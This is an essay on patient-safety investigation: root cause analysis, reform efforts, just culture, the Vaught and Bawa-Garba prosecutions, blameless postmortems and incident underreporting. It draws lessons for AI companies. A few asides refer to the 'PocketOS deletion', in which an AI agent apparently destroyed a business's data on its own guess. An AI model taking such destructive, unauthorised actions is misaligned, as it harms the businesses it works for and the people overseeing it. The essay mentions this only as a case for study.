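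Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, shows that the choice of root cause can be arbitrary. The "five whys" technique came from the carmaker Toyota, and health bodies including WHO and the Joint Commission promote it. Investigators ask why five times in a row and treat the last answer as the root cause. Card applies it to a case in which a patient received someone else's medicine. One series of questions leads from a missing wristband to a broken printer and then to the printer's poor design. A second leads from the same wristband to managers who did not think of printers as safety equipment. A third leads from two patients with similar names in one room, through a staff shortage caused by a norovirus outbreak, to a culture of "just get the job done". All three series are reasonable, and a full diagram of the incident contains more than 75 causes and contributing factors.

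The most distant cause is also not necessarily the best one to fix. A bar-code reader that blocks the medicine until the nurse has scanned the right wristband would do more to prevent a repeat than a better printer, and it would work whatever earlier failure had led to the error.

Investigators also stop at causes that suit them. Wu and colleagues describe a nurse who connected a patient's epidural painkiller to a vein, an error that could have killed the patient. The hospital's team found flaws in the catheter's design but considered them beyond its scope, so it recommended retraining staff on the equipment. Since 1999 the US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, had received 1,600 reports of the same misconnection. Peerally and colleagues say that teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", one that spares the organisation from changes it thinks it cannot make. The temptation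 would be at least as great after a failure like the PocketOS deletion. Investigators could stop at the agent's guess, Railway's tokens or Anthropic's training, and each company has a reason to prefer a cause for which it isn't responsible.

Knowing how a case ended also distorts the questions investigators ask. This is hindsight bias, and everyone who investigates a death is exposed to it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, and told others nothing about how it ended. People who had heard an ending judged it more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They also gave more weight to the details that pointed towards it.

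One of ISMP Canada's 16 causal statements is that the nurses did not roughly estimate how long a 130 mL bag would last at 28.8 mL an hour. This is accurate, but hindsight makes such a finding easy, because it describes something people failed to do without explaining why they would have thought of it. Someone who knows about the overdose can see at once that the bag would be empty by evening. On the day, 28.8 was an unremarkable number, since other infusions in the clinic ran at similar rates. One nurse in the test was shown both numbers and still saw no problem, which suggests that the error was less obvious than it looks in hindsight.

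### What hospitals recommend, and whether it works

Wu and colleagues complained in 2008 that medicine had adopted root cause analysis without testing it. They found no peer-reviewed study of whether it reduced risk. Hospitals asked what had happened, why, and what would prevent it, but seldom checked afterwards whether the risk had fallen.

In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from one 750-bed US teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. The hospital's team proposed no solutions in 196 of them. In the other 106, the most common proposals were training (20%), a change of process (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%). The paper gives the total number of proposals as both 731 and 499. The lower figure fits its average of 4.7 per analysis.

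The examples show the weakness of the recommendations more clearly than the percentages do. After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators called the counting policy "effective as written despite this occurrence" and recommended that managers emphasise it again. In another case, two patients on a unit had the same surname and the wrong one received a lung scan. Staff "were reminded of the correct procedure for identifying patients", but such a reminder would have done little to protect Joan Morris.

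Objects left inside patients, wrong-site surgery and medication errors all recurred during the eight years. Kellogg and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the solutions. They may be right, but the recurrences alone don't prove it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so surgeons would still have left some sponges inside patients even if the analyses had made such errors much rarer. Kellogg and colleagues also worked from records sent to the state, which left out much of the context in which teams had chosen their solutions.

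Hibbert and colleagues graded recommendations by strength and also found that few were strong. Wu and colleagues cite a VA study of analyses of suicidal events in which less than half of the actions taken were strong. They also cite two studies in which hospitals had fully carried out 61% and 68% of their analysts' recommendations, while Peerally and colleagues give a range of 45% to 70%.

Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. They recommended a protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another surgeon in the same hospital implanted the wrong lens, this time after picking it personally.

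Critics give several reasons why capable people produce plans like this. Most investigators are local staff with little training, and they have to finish within 45 days in the US or 60 in the UK. They also have to keep working with the colleagues they write about, so they can leave out of the report things that came up in discussion. Hospitals can't carry out many of the strongest remedies themselves. A hospital can't redesign a catheter, and Wu and colleagues point out that it makes little sense for more than 6,000 US hospitals each to train staff to work around the same flaw when the manufacturer could remove it. An AI company that can change its own model and tools is better placed to remove such flaws itself.

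Some people who use root cause analysis defend it. Wachter (2010), in *How root cause analysis can improve patient safety*, writes that a more intensive programme of analyses was the most important change his San Francisco hospital had made for safety. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 articles on hospital investigations, includes a study in which local managers rated the effect of 277 completed actions as "much better" for 47%, "better" for 37% and "worse" for none. But managers have reason to think well of their own changes, and none of the articles had full data on whether incidents recurred. The evidence that hospitals choose weak remedies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the analyses help or fail to help patients.

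### Two attempts at reform

The National Patient Safety Foundation tried to repair the method. A panel that Bagian co-chaired renamed it "root cause analysis and action", or RCA2 (pronounced "RCA squared"), because analysis alone prevents nothing. Most of the panel's rules answer a known complaint:

- A team starts within 72 hours and has four to six members, none of whom took part in the incident. They do the work in paid time, not on top of their usual duties.
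- Hospitals choose cases by how likely and how serious future harm would be, so a near miss can qualify.
- "Human error" is not an acceptable root cause. If a well-trained person made the mistake, the team has to find what made it easy to make.
- Every review produces at least one stronger or intermediate action.
- A named person, not a committee, is responsible for each action, and someone measures the result.
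- Teams recommend what they think would work best. If the chief executive, or another senior manager, rejects an action, they have to record why.

The last rule addresses the problem of teams stopping their analysis where it is convenient. A remedy may still be expensive, but a named senior person decides whether to adopt it, rather than a team that might censor itself. The rule on measurement is looser than it sounds. The panel also wants hospitals to track outcomes, but for any single action it accepts a record that staff carried it out, so a hospital could follow the rule for years without learning whether fewer patients were harmed.

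England changed which incidents hospitals must investigate. Under its old Serious Incident Framework, hospitals had to investigate every event that met a definition which, according to *Closing investigations*, took up almost two pages. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) reports that the health service introduced a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022 and made it mandatory from autumn 2023. Hospitals now investigate fewer cases, which they choose according to national rules and local priorities, and should put more effort into improvement. Investigators look at how people, tasks, equipment, surroundings, the organisation and outside pressures interact, instead of tracing an incident back to a root cause.

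*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems at a mental health trust, a public body serving about 1.4 million people. The trust had completed 28 of the more thorough investigations in a year under the old framework and seven in a year under the new one. The researchers scored all seven new reports and a random seven of the 28 old ones from 0 to 2 on eight measures of quality. The average score was 1.09 for the old reports and 1.73 for the new ones. The new reports scored much higher on involving patients and families and on examining the whole system. They also scored higher on treating human error as a symptom and on avoiding hindsight, but with so few reports those differences could be due to chance.

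The recommendations improved much less. The new reports contained about 135, compared with 57 in the old ones, and in both sets most belonged to the least effective category. Reminders to follow existing policy or standards made up 16% of the old recommendations and 19% of the new. Updates to procedures rose from 5% to 18%, and checks on whether staff were complying rose from 4% to 11%. The old reports had two recommendations for physical changes, one of them lockers for mobile phones, and the new reports had none.

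Fourteen reports from one trust can't settle the question, and mental health is a difficult field for any method of investigation. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* cites research in which investigators of events such as suicides rarely found a root cause. But the findings from the fourteen reports fit the rest of the evidence. A better theory of causes doesn't give a ward the money or authority to rebuild anything. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* also points out that investigators tend to spend little of their time on recommendations, and a new way of looking for causes won't change that by itself.

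The English reform also lets hospitals choose which cases to review, so they can leave out the awkward ones. This comparison could not measure that drawback. The surgeons who discussed errors much more often than physicians did, by contrast, had to present every death and complication.

### Learning from what goes right

Some critics think investigators are studying the wrong events. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, calls the traditional approach Safety-I because it defines safety as the absence of failures. He argues for Safety-II, which studies how work succeeds. Nurses and doctors constantly adjust to interruptions, missing information and awkward equipment. The patient is nearly always fine, but occasionally the same adjustments end in harm. An investigator who sees only the harmful cases may ban a shortcut without realising that the ward depends on it. Failures are also rare, so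 investigators who study only failures ignore nearly all the available evidence.

The fluorouracil investigation contains an example that supports Hollnagel's argument. After the death, the clinic added a brightly coloured label with the information needed to program the pump. A few months later, an observer from the investigating team watched one nurse set up an infusion and another check it. Both did their tasks correctly, but neither seemed to look at the new label. They read the rate from the old white one, as they always had. Nothing went wrong, so no incident report would have revealed this.

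But the same case also shows why success alone is a poor guide. Staff had believed the hospital's systems were safe because they had seen few or no serious incidents. Throughout that time, the pump had lacked safeguards and the label had displayed a number 24 times the hourly rate. Nothing in a smooth afternoon at the clinic suggested that these were the details to worry about, and the observer was watching that pump only because a patient had died.

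Studying failures is compatible with studying ordinary work, and England's safety strategy now includes both. Studying ordinary work takes a lot of staff time in a hospital, because someone has to stand on a ward and watch. It should be easier with AI agents, since a developer that keeps transcripts can compare a failed run with thousands of runs on similar tasks in which nothing went wrong.

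## Just culture: separating honest error from recklessness

The investigators in Alberta learned much of what went wrong with the fluorouracil pump by interviewing staff, who might have said far less if they had expected punishment. Just culture is meant to make such candour safe by protecting staff from punishment for honest error, but not for recklessness.

### Neither amnesty nor ordinary discipline

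Just culture owes much to Reason (1997), the psychologist who devised the Swiss cheese model. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, he rejected both a blame-free policy and punishment for every error. He argued that staff usually know which colleagues habitually bend the rules, and that they lose faith in an employer that lets them carry on. He thought such people were few, and estimated from experience rather than a count that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

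Just culture also differs from ordinary discipline, which often depends on how badly things turned out. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a guide for hospital executives, describes a Dallas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors. An error that did no harm added 5 points and a death added 70, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. A drunk nurse might score under 20 if the patient escaped harm, while a careful nurse could score over 80 if the patient died.

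Punishing people for breaking rules, whatever the outcome, avoids that absurdity but discourages honest reporting. Marx cites one US airline where over half of maintenance mishaps involved someone knowingly breaking company policy. Most of these breaches were shortcuts that had become normal, and the mechanics did not realise how much risk these shortcuts added. If an airline punishes every breach, its employees will say they followed the procedure, and it will never hear about the shortcuts.

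Dekker's *Just Culture* describes a retributive version of just culture, in which an employer asks which rule someone broke, whether the breach crossed a line and what the consequences should be. An employer taking a restorative approach starts from the harm and asks who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to meet that need. The people hurt include patients and families, and often the staff member who made the mistake. *Restorative Just Culture* treats the usual schemes for grading culpability as retributive, since they typically end in warnings and suspensions. Two hospitals can therefore both claim a just culture and respond quite differently to the same incident.

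### Reason's test and decision tree

In the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, reviewers ask whether a comparable person, in the same situation with the same knowledge, would have acted the same way. If the answer is probably yes, blaming the individual only hides what is wrong with the system. Reason would also ask the person's peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't make a similar mistake.

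The test is one step in a longer decision tree, which a reviewer applies separately to each unsafe act in an incident:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, this is sabotage or something close to it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken drugs or alcohol without authorisation? A medical reason counts as mitigation. Reason's example is a co-pilot, drowsy from treating himself for a tapeworm, who misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out below the height of the airfield.
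3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable and correct, the act may be reckless. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
4. Does the act pass the substitution test? If not, the reviewer looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. Where there are gaps, the error is largely blameless. Where there are none, it may be negligent.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history doesn't make this error more culpable, but it may call for training or a different job.

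A person can fail the substitution test without being culpable. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail crash in London in 1988. A properly trained colleague would have done the work differently, so the technician fails the test. Under Reason's tree he is still not to blame, because he was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately.

The test can also be too lenient, because it compares people with their peers, and a whole profession can share a bad habit. A doctor who doesn't clean his hands between patients will pass if half his colleagues don't either.

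### Marx's three classes

In 2001 Marx used four overlapping categories for conduct, namely human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. In one of his examples, a hospital worker draws blood early in the morning from a patient annoyed by the bright lights. She turns them off to let the patient rest and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although the rules say to do it at the bedside. There she mistakenly labels another patient's tube as well, and the first patient later has a bad reaction to a transfusion. Her conduct fits the categories of human error, negligence and knowing violation, but not recklessness, because she saw no serious risk in what she did.

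By 2007, when PSNet published *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, Marx had reduced the scheme to three classes that US hospitals now commonly use. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person underestimates or believes is justified, such as a nurse skipping a second identity check because they know the patient. Reckless behaviour is a conscious choice to endanger others, such as driving drunk. Managers should respond to error by improving the system and to at-risk behaviour mainly with coaching, and should punish recklessness even if nobody was hurt.

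The woman with the tubes fits the middle class, at-risk behavior. According to Marx, nurse managers also see this class as the largest source of harm. But the class an act belongs to depends partly on what the employer has been tolerating. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for operating without scrubbing, yet the same surgeon can skip hand-cleaning on half his ward visits and nobody objects. Marx says a hospital may declare it reckless to omit the time-out, a pause before surgery to confirm the patient and the procedure. If it then ignores the omissions, they go back to being at-risk.

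In a Spanish experiment, people struggled to apply the three classes consistently. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short animated films of incidents to 449 health workers, managers, journalists and patients' representatives. The viewers' classifications matched the researchers' in 48.4% of cases, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher for reckless behaviour, at 67.4%, than for honest error or at-risk behaviour. The researchers chose borderline acts, so everyday agreement is probably higher. But none of the patients in the films died, and a death would have made calm judgement harder. Failure to check a patient's identity was among the acts that viewers most often called reckless, although it is one of Marx's standard examples of at-risk behaviour.

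### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks better definitions won't solve this. In his article *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) argues that people assign culpability to an act afterwards rather than discover it there, and that they could always have described the event differently. He gives the example of a British surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died. The remedy depends on how people describe the deaths, which could also be evidence that the country did too little to check surgeons arriving from abroad, or that the hospital lacked quality control and gave him only medical students as assistants.

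Dekker finds the same problem in Reason's decision tree. Someone has to decide whether a procedure was workable, and a gap in training may be normal for the industry. Under a European aviation directive, states should not prosecute people who report incidents, except for gross negligence, but each state's courts decide what counts as gross negligence. Dekker therefore thinks the important question is who draws the line. He wants safety staff outside the normal management chain to handle incidents, with the person's peers taking part in decisions. He also wants prosecutors to have expert help, or a judge to screen their cases. He admits that each arrangement has risks. For instance, a regulator with its own prosecutor may want to blame a pilot for an accident that the regulator's poor oversight helped cause.

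Dekker overstates what the philosophical part of this argument proves. Drawing the line takes judgement, but some judgements are better than others, and the Spanish viewers agreed fairly well about recklessness. Reason had already given part of the decision to a "jury" of peers. The practical part is much stronger. People deciding whether to talk consider everyone who might later judge them, and an employer can't make promises for a prosecutor. In New Zealand, pilots began switching off their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors obtained a recording to use against two pilots who had survived a fatal crash.

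### RaDonda Vaught

On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old with a bleed in her brain, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was alert but claustrophobic, and a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. The scanning staff asked for an intensive care nurse to give it, because their own nurses could not monitor her.

CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a report by federal hospital inspectors, records that the pharmacy approved the order at 2:49 pm and that the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took vecuronium from a computerised medicine cabinet ten minutes later. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, she had looked for Versed under the patient's name and not found it, so she used the override, which releases a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.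 While talking to a trainee about another task, she typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list. She gave the injection and left. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

Vaught reported the error immediately. The hospital fired her eight days later. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. She lost her licence and received three years' probation, as Healthcare Innovation's *Patient Safety Leaders Respond to Prosecution of Medication Error* reports.

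The hospital's policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but gave no guidance on monitoring patients who had received one. A working group that first met in January 2018 took vecuronium off the override list, a change the hospital could have made before the patient died. Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Worker's Worst Fear* (2022) counts at least 19 points at which a different decision or safeguard could have prevented the death.

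Reason's tree leads to different judgements about different parts of what Vaught did. Prosecutors emphasised the override, although ISMP, the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, points out that nearly every hospital with such cabinets has an override function. Sedation for a scan was hardly an emergency, so using the override was probably a common shortcut. Picking the wrong drug looks like plain human error. ECRI's *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors* reports that wrong-drug errors were common among 261 incidents involving paralysing drugs of this type. Those incidents show that other people have made the same mistake, but not that a typical nurse would also have missed the warnings on the screen and the vial and then left the patient alone. A fair reviewer could accept picking the wrong drug as an honest error and hesitate over the rest.

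The jury rejected the charge of recklessness and convicted her of criminal negligence, which means failing to notice a serious risk that one should have noticed. Marx would normally reserve punishment for people who notice the risk and ignore it, because he thinks a threat can't deter someone who doesn't know she is doing anything dangerous. He also quotes the opposing view, from the commentary on a model criminal code, that the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to pay attention. Tennessee law reflects that view, and hospitals can't change the law through their own policies.

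Prosecutors also used Vaught's own disclosures against her in court, as ISMP complained. The hospital had been less open, but prosecutors charged only the nurse. WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say* reports the inspectors' finding that a Vanderbilt doctor apparently told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of bleeding and that talk of a medication error was hearsay.

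The evidence that the case reduced reporting is thin. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney interviewed eight nurses at one hospital in the months after the verdict. All of them thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some had become more defensive and would no longer accept a doctor's spoken order, even if waiting for a written one delayed treatment. Interviews with eight volunteers can't show how many errors went unreported, and nobody has published a convincing count of reports from before and after the trial. In March 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from prosecution for unintended harm, with exceptions for wilful or malicious conduct.

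### Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived at Leicester Royal Infirmary in England on February 18, 2011, with vomiting, diarrhoea and difficulty breathing. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in her sixth year of specialist training, diagnosed a stomach infection and dehydration, but Jack had pneumonia, which had led to sepsis. Blood tests showed early on that he was very ill, and she gave him fluids and ordered an X-ray. The image was ready at about 12:30, but she did not look at it until about 3:00. He received antibiotics an hour later. In the evening, on another ward, he was given his usual heart medicine, enalapril, which was dangerous in his condition. Bawa-Garba had left it off his prescription but had not told anyone to withhold it. When his heart stopped, she briefly halted the resuscitation because she mistook him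 for a child who was not to be resuscitated. Jack died that night.

She had recently returned from more than a year of maternity leave and was covering for an absent colleague. The consultant in charge was teaching in another city until the late afternoon, and when she described Jack's results to him, he did not go to see the boy. A computer failure delayed other blood results by hours.

In November 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a suspended two-year prison sentence. A nurse, Isabel Amaro, received the same sentence. A professional tribunal then took account of the hospital's failings and suspended Bawa-Garba for a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that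 August. It reasoned that the jury had judged how bad her conduct was on one day, while the tribunal had to judge what the public needed in future.

The courts used much the same facts to answer different questions, which illustrates Dekker's point. They also disagreed with many doctors about the substitution test. Prosecution experts told the jury that a competent doctor would have recognised how ill Jack was. Thousands of doctors thought they might also have missed it on such a shift. Both groups could be right, because a doctor who would recognise sepsis in a quiet clinic may miss it while doing two people's work.

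The effect on candour showed up first in doctors' reflective notes, the accounts of their own mistakes that trainees write as part of their education. Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's notes against her, and some stopped writing frankly or urged others to stop. Her defence organisation, the Medical Protection Society, said that the jury never saw her training portfolio. The fear therefore rested partly on a misunderstanding, but it could still make doctors less candid. In June 2018, a government review under the surgeon Norman Williams recommended that regulators lose the power to demand such notes. As in the Vaught case, the fear is well documented, but there is little evidence of how much it changed incident reporting.

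### The case for accountability

Robert Wachter and the intensive care specialist Peter Pronovost, both leaders of the patient safety movement, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that the movement had taken "no blame" too far. Their concern was clinicians who repeatedly ignored rules they knew, even though the rules worked and were easy to follow, not people like Vaught. Many hospitals had spent years on posters, training and dispensers by every bed, yet staff still often failed to clean their hands. Wachter and Pronovost argued that, at some point, the system no longer explains such failures.

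They proposed specific penalties. A doctor who kept failing to clean his hands might lose the right to see patients for a week, and a surgeon who kept skipping the time-out might be barred from operating for two weeks. Before penalizing anyone, the hospital had to have good evidence for the rule, remove obstacles to following it, measure compliance fairly and warn the person. These conditions address most of Dekker's worries about arbitrary line-drawing, because staff know in advance what will be punished. They also fix the weakness of the substitution test, since a bad habit is no longer excused just because it is common.

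Marx's account of hospital discipline also supports the argument. He told PSNet that hospitals judged doctors and nurses differently for the same lapse, and that doctors often faced no action if no harm followed. A policy that never punishes anyone can leave those informal privileges intact. Wachter and Pronovost's distinction is similar to the one made by Bosk's surgeons, who forgave technical errors and punished breaches of duty.

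Patients and their families have a claim that does not depend on whether punishment improves safety. Someone whose child has died wants to know what happened, and an injured patient may need money for care or living expenses. Marx would separate these needs from discipline. New Zealand does so by compensating people for medical injuries from a public scheme, without requiring families to prove that a doctor was at fault. An explanation is harder to provide. Dekker concedes that rules protecting people who report errors can keep information from families who have every right to it. After Murphey's death, Vanderbilt reached a settlement that kept her family from discussing the case publicly. Her family had at least as much reason to hold the hospital to account as to blame the nurse.

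Dekker answers that people can be held accountable without being blamed. A nurse can give a full account, face the family and help to redesign the cabinet without being put on trial. This is a good answer for honest error, but it is less convincing for a surgeon who keeps skipping time-outs after fully explaining his reasons several times.

### Whether just-culture programmes change anything

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality collects surveys that ask hospital staff, among other things, whether they feel their mistakes are held against them. On average, 43% of answers about punishment were favourable in its 2007 report. The figure was 47% in its 2018 report, the lowest score of any topic in that survey. By then, hospitals had been training staff in just culture for more than a decade. Marc Edwards, a physician who studies how doctors review each other's work, reported in 2018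 that most of the US hospitals he surveyed had adopted just culture, but he found no clear sign that adoption had improved these scores.

The set of surveyed hospitals changed from year to year, and those with a serious blame problem may have been more likely to adopt the policy, which would hide some of its benefit. Many may also have adopted it in name only. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes managers who could recite the three classes correctly while their own personnel rules contradicted them. *Effects of Just Culture and Empowerment on Patient Safety Activities* found that nurses who saw more just culture around them also reported doing more for patient safety. But a survey at a single point in time can't show whether the culture changed their behaviour or whether well-run wards simply have more of both.

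The best-known restorative programme is at Mersey Care, a health service trust in north-west England that mainly provides mental health and community care. From 2016 its managers tried to settle incidents by talking to everyone affected before considering a disciplinary investigation. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues reported in 2019 that suspensions and dismissals had fallen, staff were reporting more incidents, and more staff were asking for support. They estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's costs.

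The fall in suspensions shows little more than that the trust carried out its policy of suspending fewer people. The rise in reporting is more interesting, but the trust was absorbing other organisations in the same period and the study had no comparison group. Dekker and the trust's chief executive were among the authors. These limitations do not make the results wrong. Staff who avoided a needless suspension benefited, but the study did not establish that patients were safer.

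### The blameless postmortem

Software companies adopted these ideas with fewer reservations. In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, published *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*, which drew openly on Dekker. When a software change broke the site, Etsy asked the engineer who made it to describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed. Etsy reasoned that the action must have made sense to the engineer at the time, and that if nobody found out why, it would make sense to the next engineer too. The company gave a yearly award, a three-armed sweater, to the person who had broken the site in the most surprising way.

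Google made the practice more formal. Its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to resolve it, its causes and the follow-up actions. Teams agree beforehand on what triggers one, such as any loss of data or an outage above a certain length, which makes it harder to leave out embarrassing cases. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it as widely as possible. New engineers re-enact old incidents as training. The book credits the blameless approach to healthcare and aviation, and hospitals can now learn from how software teams have developed it.

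Blameless review is easier for software companies because their failures usually don't kill anyone. An engineer who takes a shopping site down for an hour doesn't risk losing a licence, being prosecuted or having to face a grieving family. The company can often restore the service before it starts writing the review. It also owns the system, so the people who find a flaw can fix it the same week, which hospital staff can seldom do. Failures are frequent enough that writing about them is a routine part of the job. Neither company has published a controlled test of whether blameless reviews led to fewer outages, so the evidence for the practice is mostly the experience of engineers who like it.

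Companies that build AI agents have inherited this tradition, and it suits their engineers well enough, whether or not a model can be culpable. It suits the companies less well once an agent damages someone else's business. Railway's engineers could write a blameless account of the PocketOS deletion for one another, but the lawyers Crane had contacted might ask to read it.

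## Underreporting in medicine and what reduces it

Critics of the Vaught prosecution feared that nurses would report fewer errors, while the researchers at Mersey Care took a rise in reports as an encouraging sign. Both treated the number of reports as a measure of candour. Many hospitals also chart that number as a measure of safety, where a rise suggests that care has become less safe. The number is a poor measure of both, because several things can change it at once.

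### What a count of reports contains

Underreporting is the gap between the incidents that occur and those that reach the body meant to learn from them. If each report describes one incident, then:

reports = events × share noticed × share of noticed events reported

Here, noticing an event means recognising it as an incident. A nurse who sees an infection develop around a catheter but regards it as a normal part of hospital life has not noticed it. The table shows two possible years for an imaginary hospital, both with the same starting point.

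| Year | Events | Share noticed | Share of noticed events reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| Safer year, staff more willing to report | 800 | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| More dangerous year, staff overstretched | 1,250 | 40% | 12% | 60 |

Reports double in the safer year although harm falls by a fifth, and they fall by 40% in the more dangerous year although harm rises by a quarter. A manager who saw only the report counts in the last column would mistake the safer year for the more dangerous one. An AI company that counted the agent failures its engineers reported could make the same mistake.

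People who run reporting systems can't always tell why reports have fallen. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, describes a fall in reports to an Air Charter Safety Foundation programme. The foundation thought that flying might have become safer, or that winter weather and holiday traffic might have pushed up the earlier figures. It also warned that employees might be taking part less.

*Incident reporting and patient safety* calls hospitals' monthly counts largely uninformative, "except as an index of the staff's willingness to report". The counts are an imperfect index of willingness too, since they also change with the number of events. *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems* concludes that hospitals can't use reports to measure error rates, compare themselves with one another or track change over time.

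### Measuring the gap

To measure underreporting, researchers need a count of events that doesn't depend on reports, and they usually get it from patients' records. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, used a method in which nurses or pharmacists search the records of discharged patients for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. Each trigger prompts a closer look at whether care harmed the patient, and a doctor has to confirm the result.

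The researchers applied this method to 795 patients from three large US hospitals and compared it with two others. Together the three methods found 393 adverse events. Record review found 354, an automated screen of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found four. All three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so there is little reason to expect much better reporting at an ordinary hospital.

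The figure of four may be slightly too low. The three results add up to exactly 393, which suggests that the researchers credited each event to a single method even if two had found it. But when they checked everything known about the patients at one of the hospitals, they found that record review had identified about 95% of those who had suffered an adverse event, and the reporting system had identified none.

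Records contain only what somebody wrote down, and they often omit near misses. Record review also counts harm that nobody could have prevented, which staff might reasonably not think of as an incident. So the studies that measure underreporting provide much more evidence about harm than about errors that staff caught in time.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has made the best national estimates of underreporting. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Doctors reviewed the records and identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained these events, and got answers about 293.

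The systems had captured 40 of the events, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Four of the unreported deaths were from excessive bleeding after treatment with blood thinners. Hospitals may have overlooked some reports because the request came two years after the events, and some hospitals, worried about liability, may have withheld others, but that could hardly explain most of the missing reports.

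The inspector general repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that hospitals missed about half of harm events, compared with 86% before. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the later study gave hospitals credit for events in "other surveillance systems" as well as in incident reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* notes that 54% of the captured events came up in reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. Much of the improvement may therefore come from hospitals searching for harm rather than from staff becoming more willing to report it.

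The headline also leaves out the uncertain cases. Of the 266 events that hospitals answered questions about, they had definitely captured 94 (35%), and the investigators couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%.

Making reports compulsory did not end underreporting either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of those 94 events to an outside body, but hospitals reported only five. Two of the ten unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals misread the rules. One didn't report an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* (2025) lists a similar finding from that September, that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls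 that caused major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital.

Surgeons' duty to present their cases seems to have worked better than this. A duty to report is probably much less effective when the people who have to report decide which events qualify and nobody checks.

### Better-led units recorded more errors

The best-known evidence that the climate on a ward affects reporting comes from *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). Edmondson originally expected to find that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork made fewer drug errors, and she studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately filled in a questionnaire about their unit and its nurse manager.

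She found the reverse of what she expected. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Ratings of the unit's relationships and performance correlated with detected errors about as strongly. The error rates varied tenfold, from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, which would have made the best-led units look dangerous.

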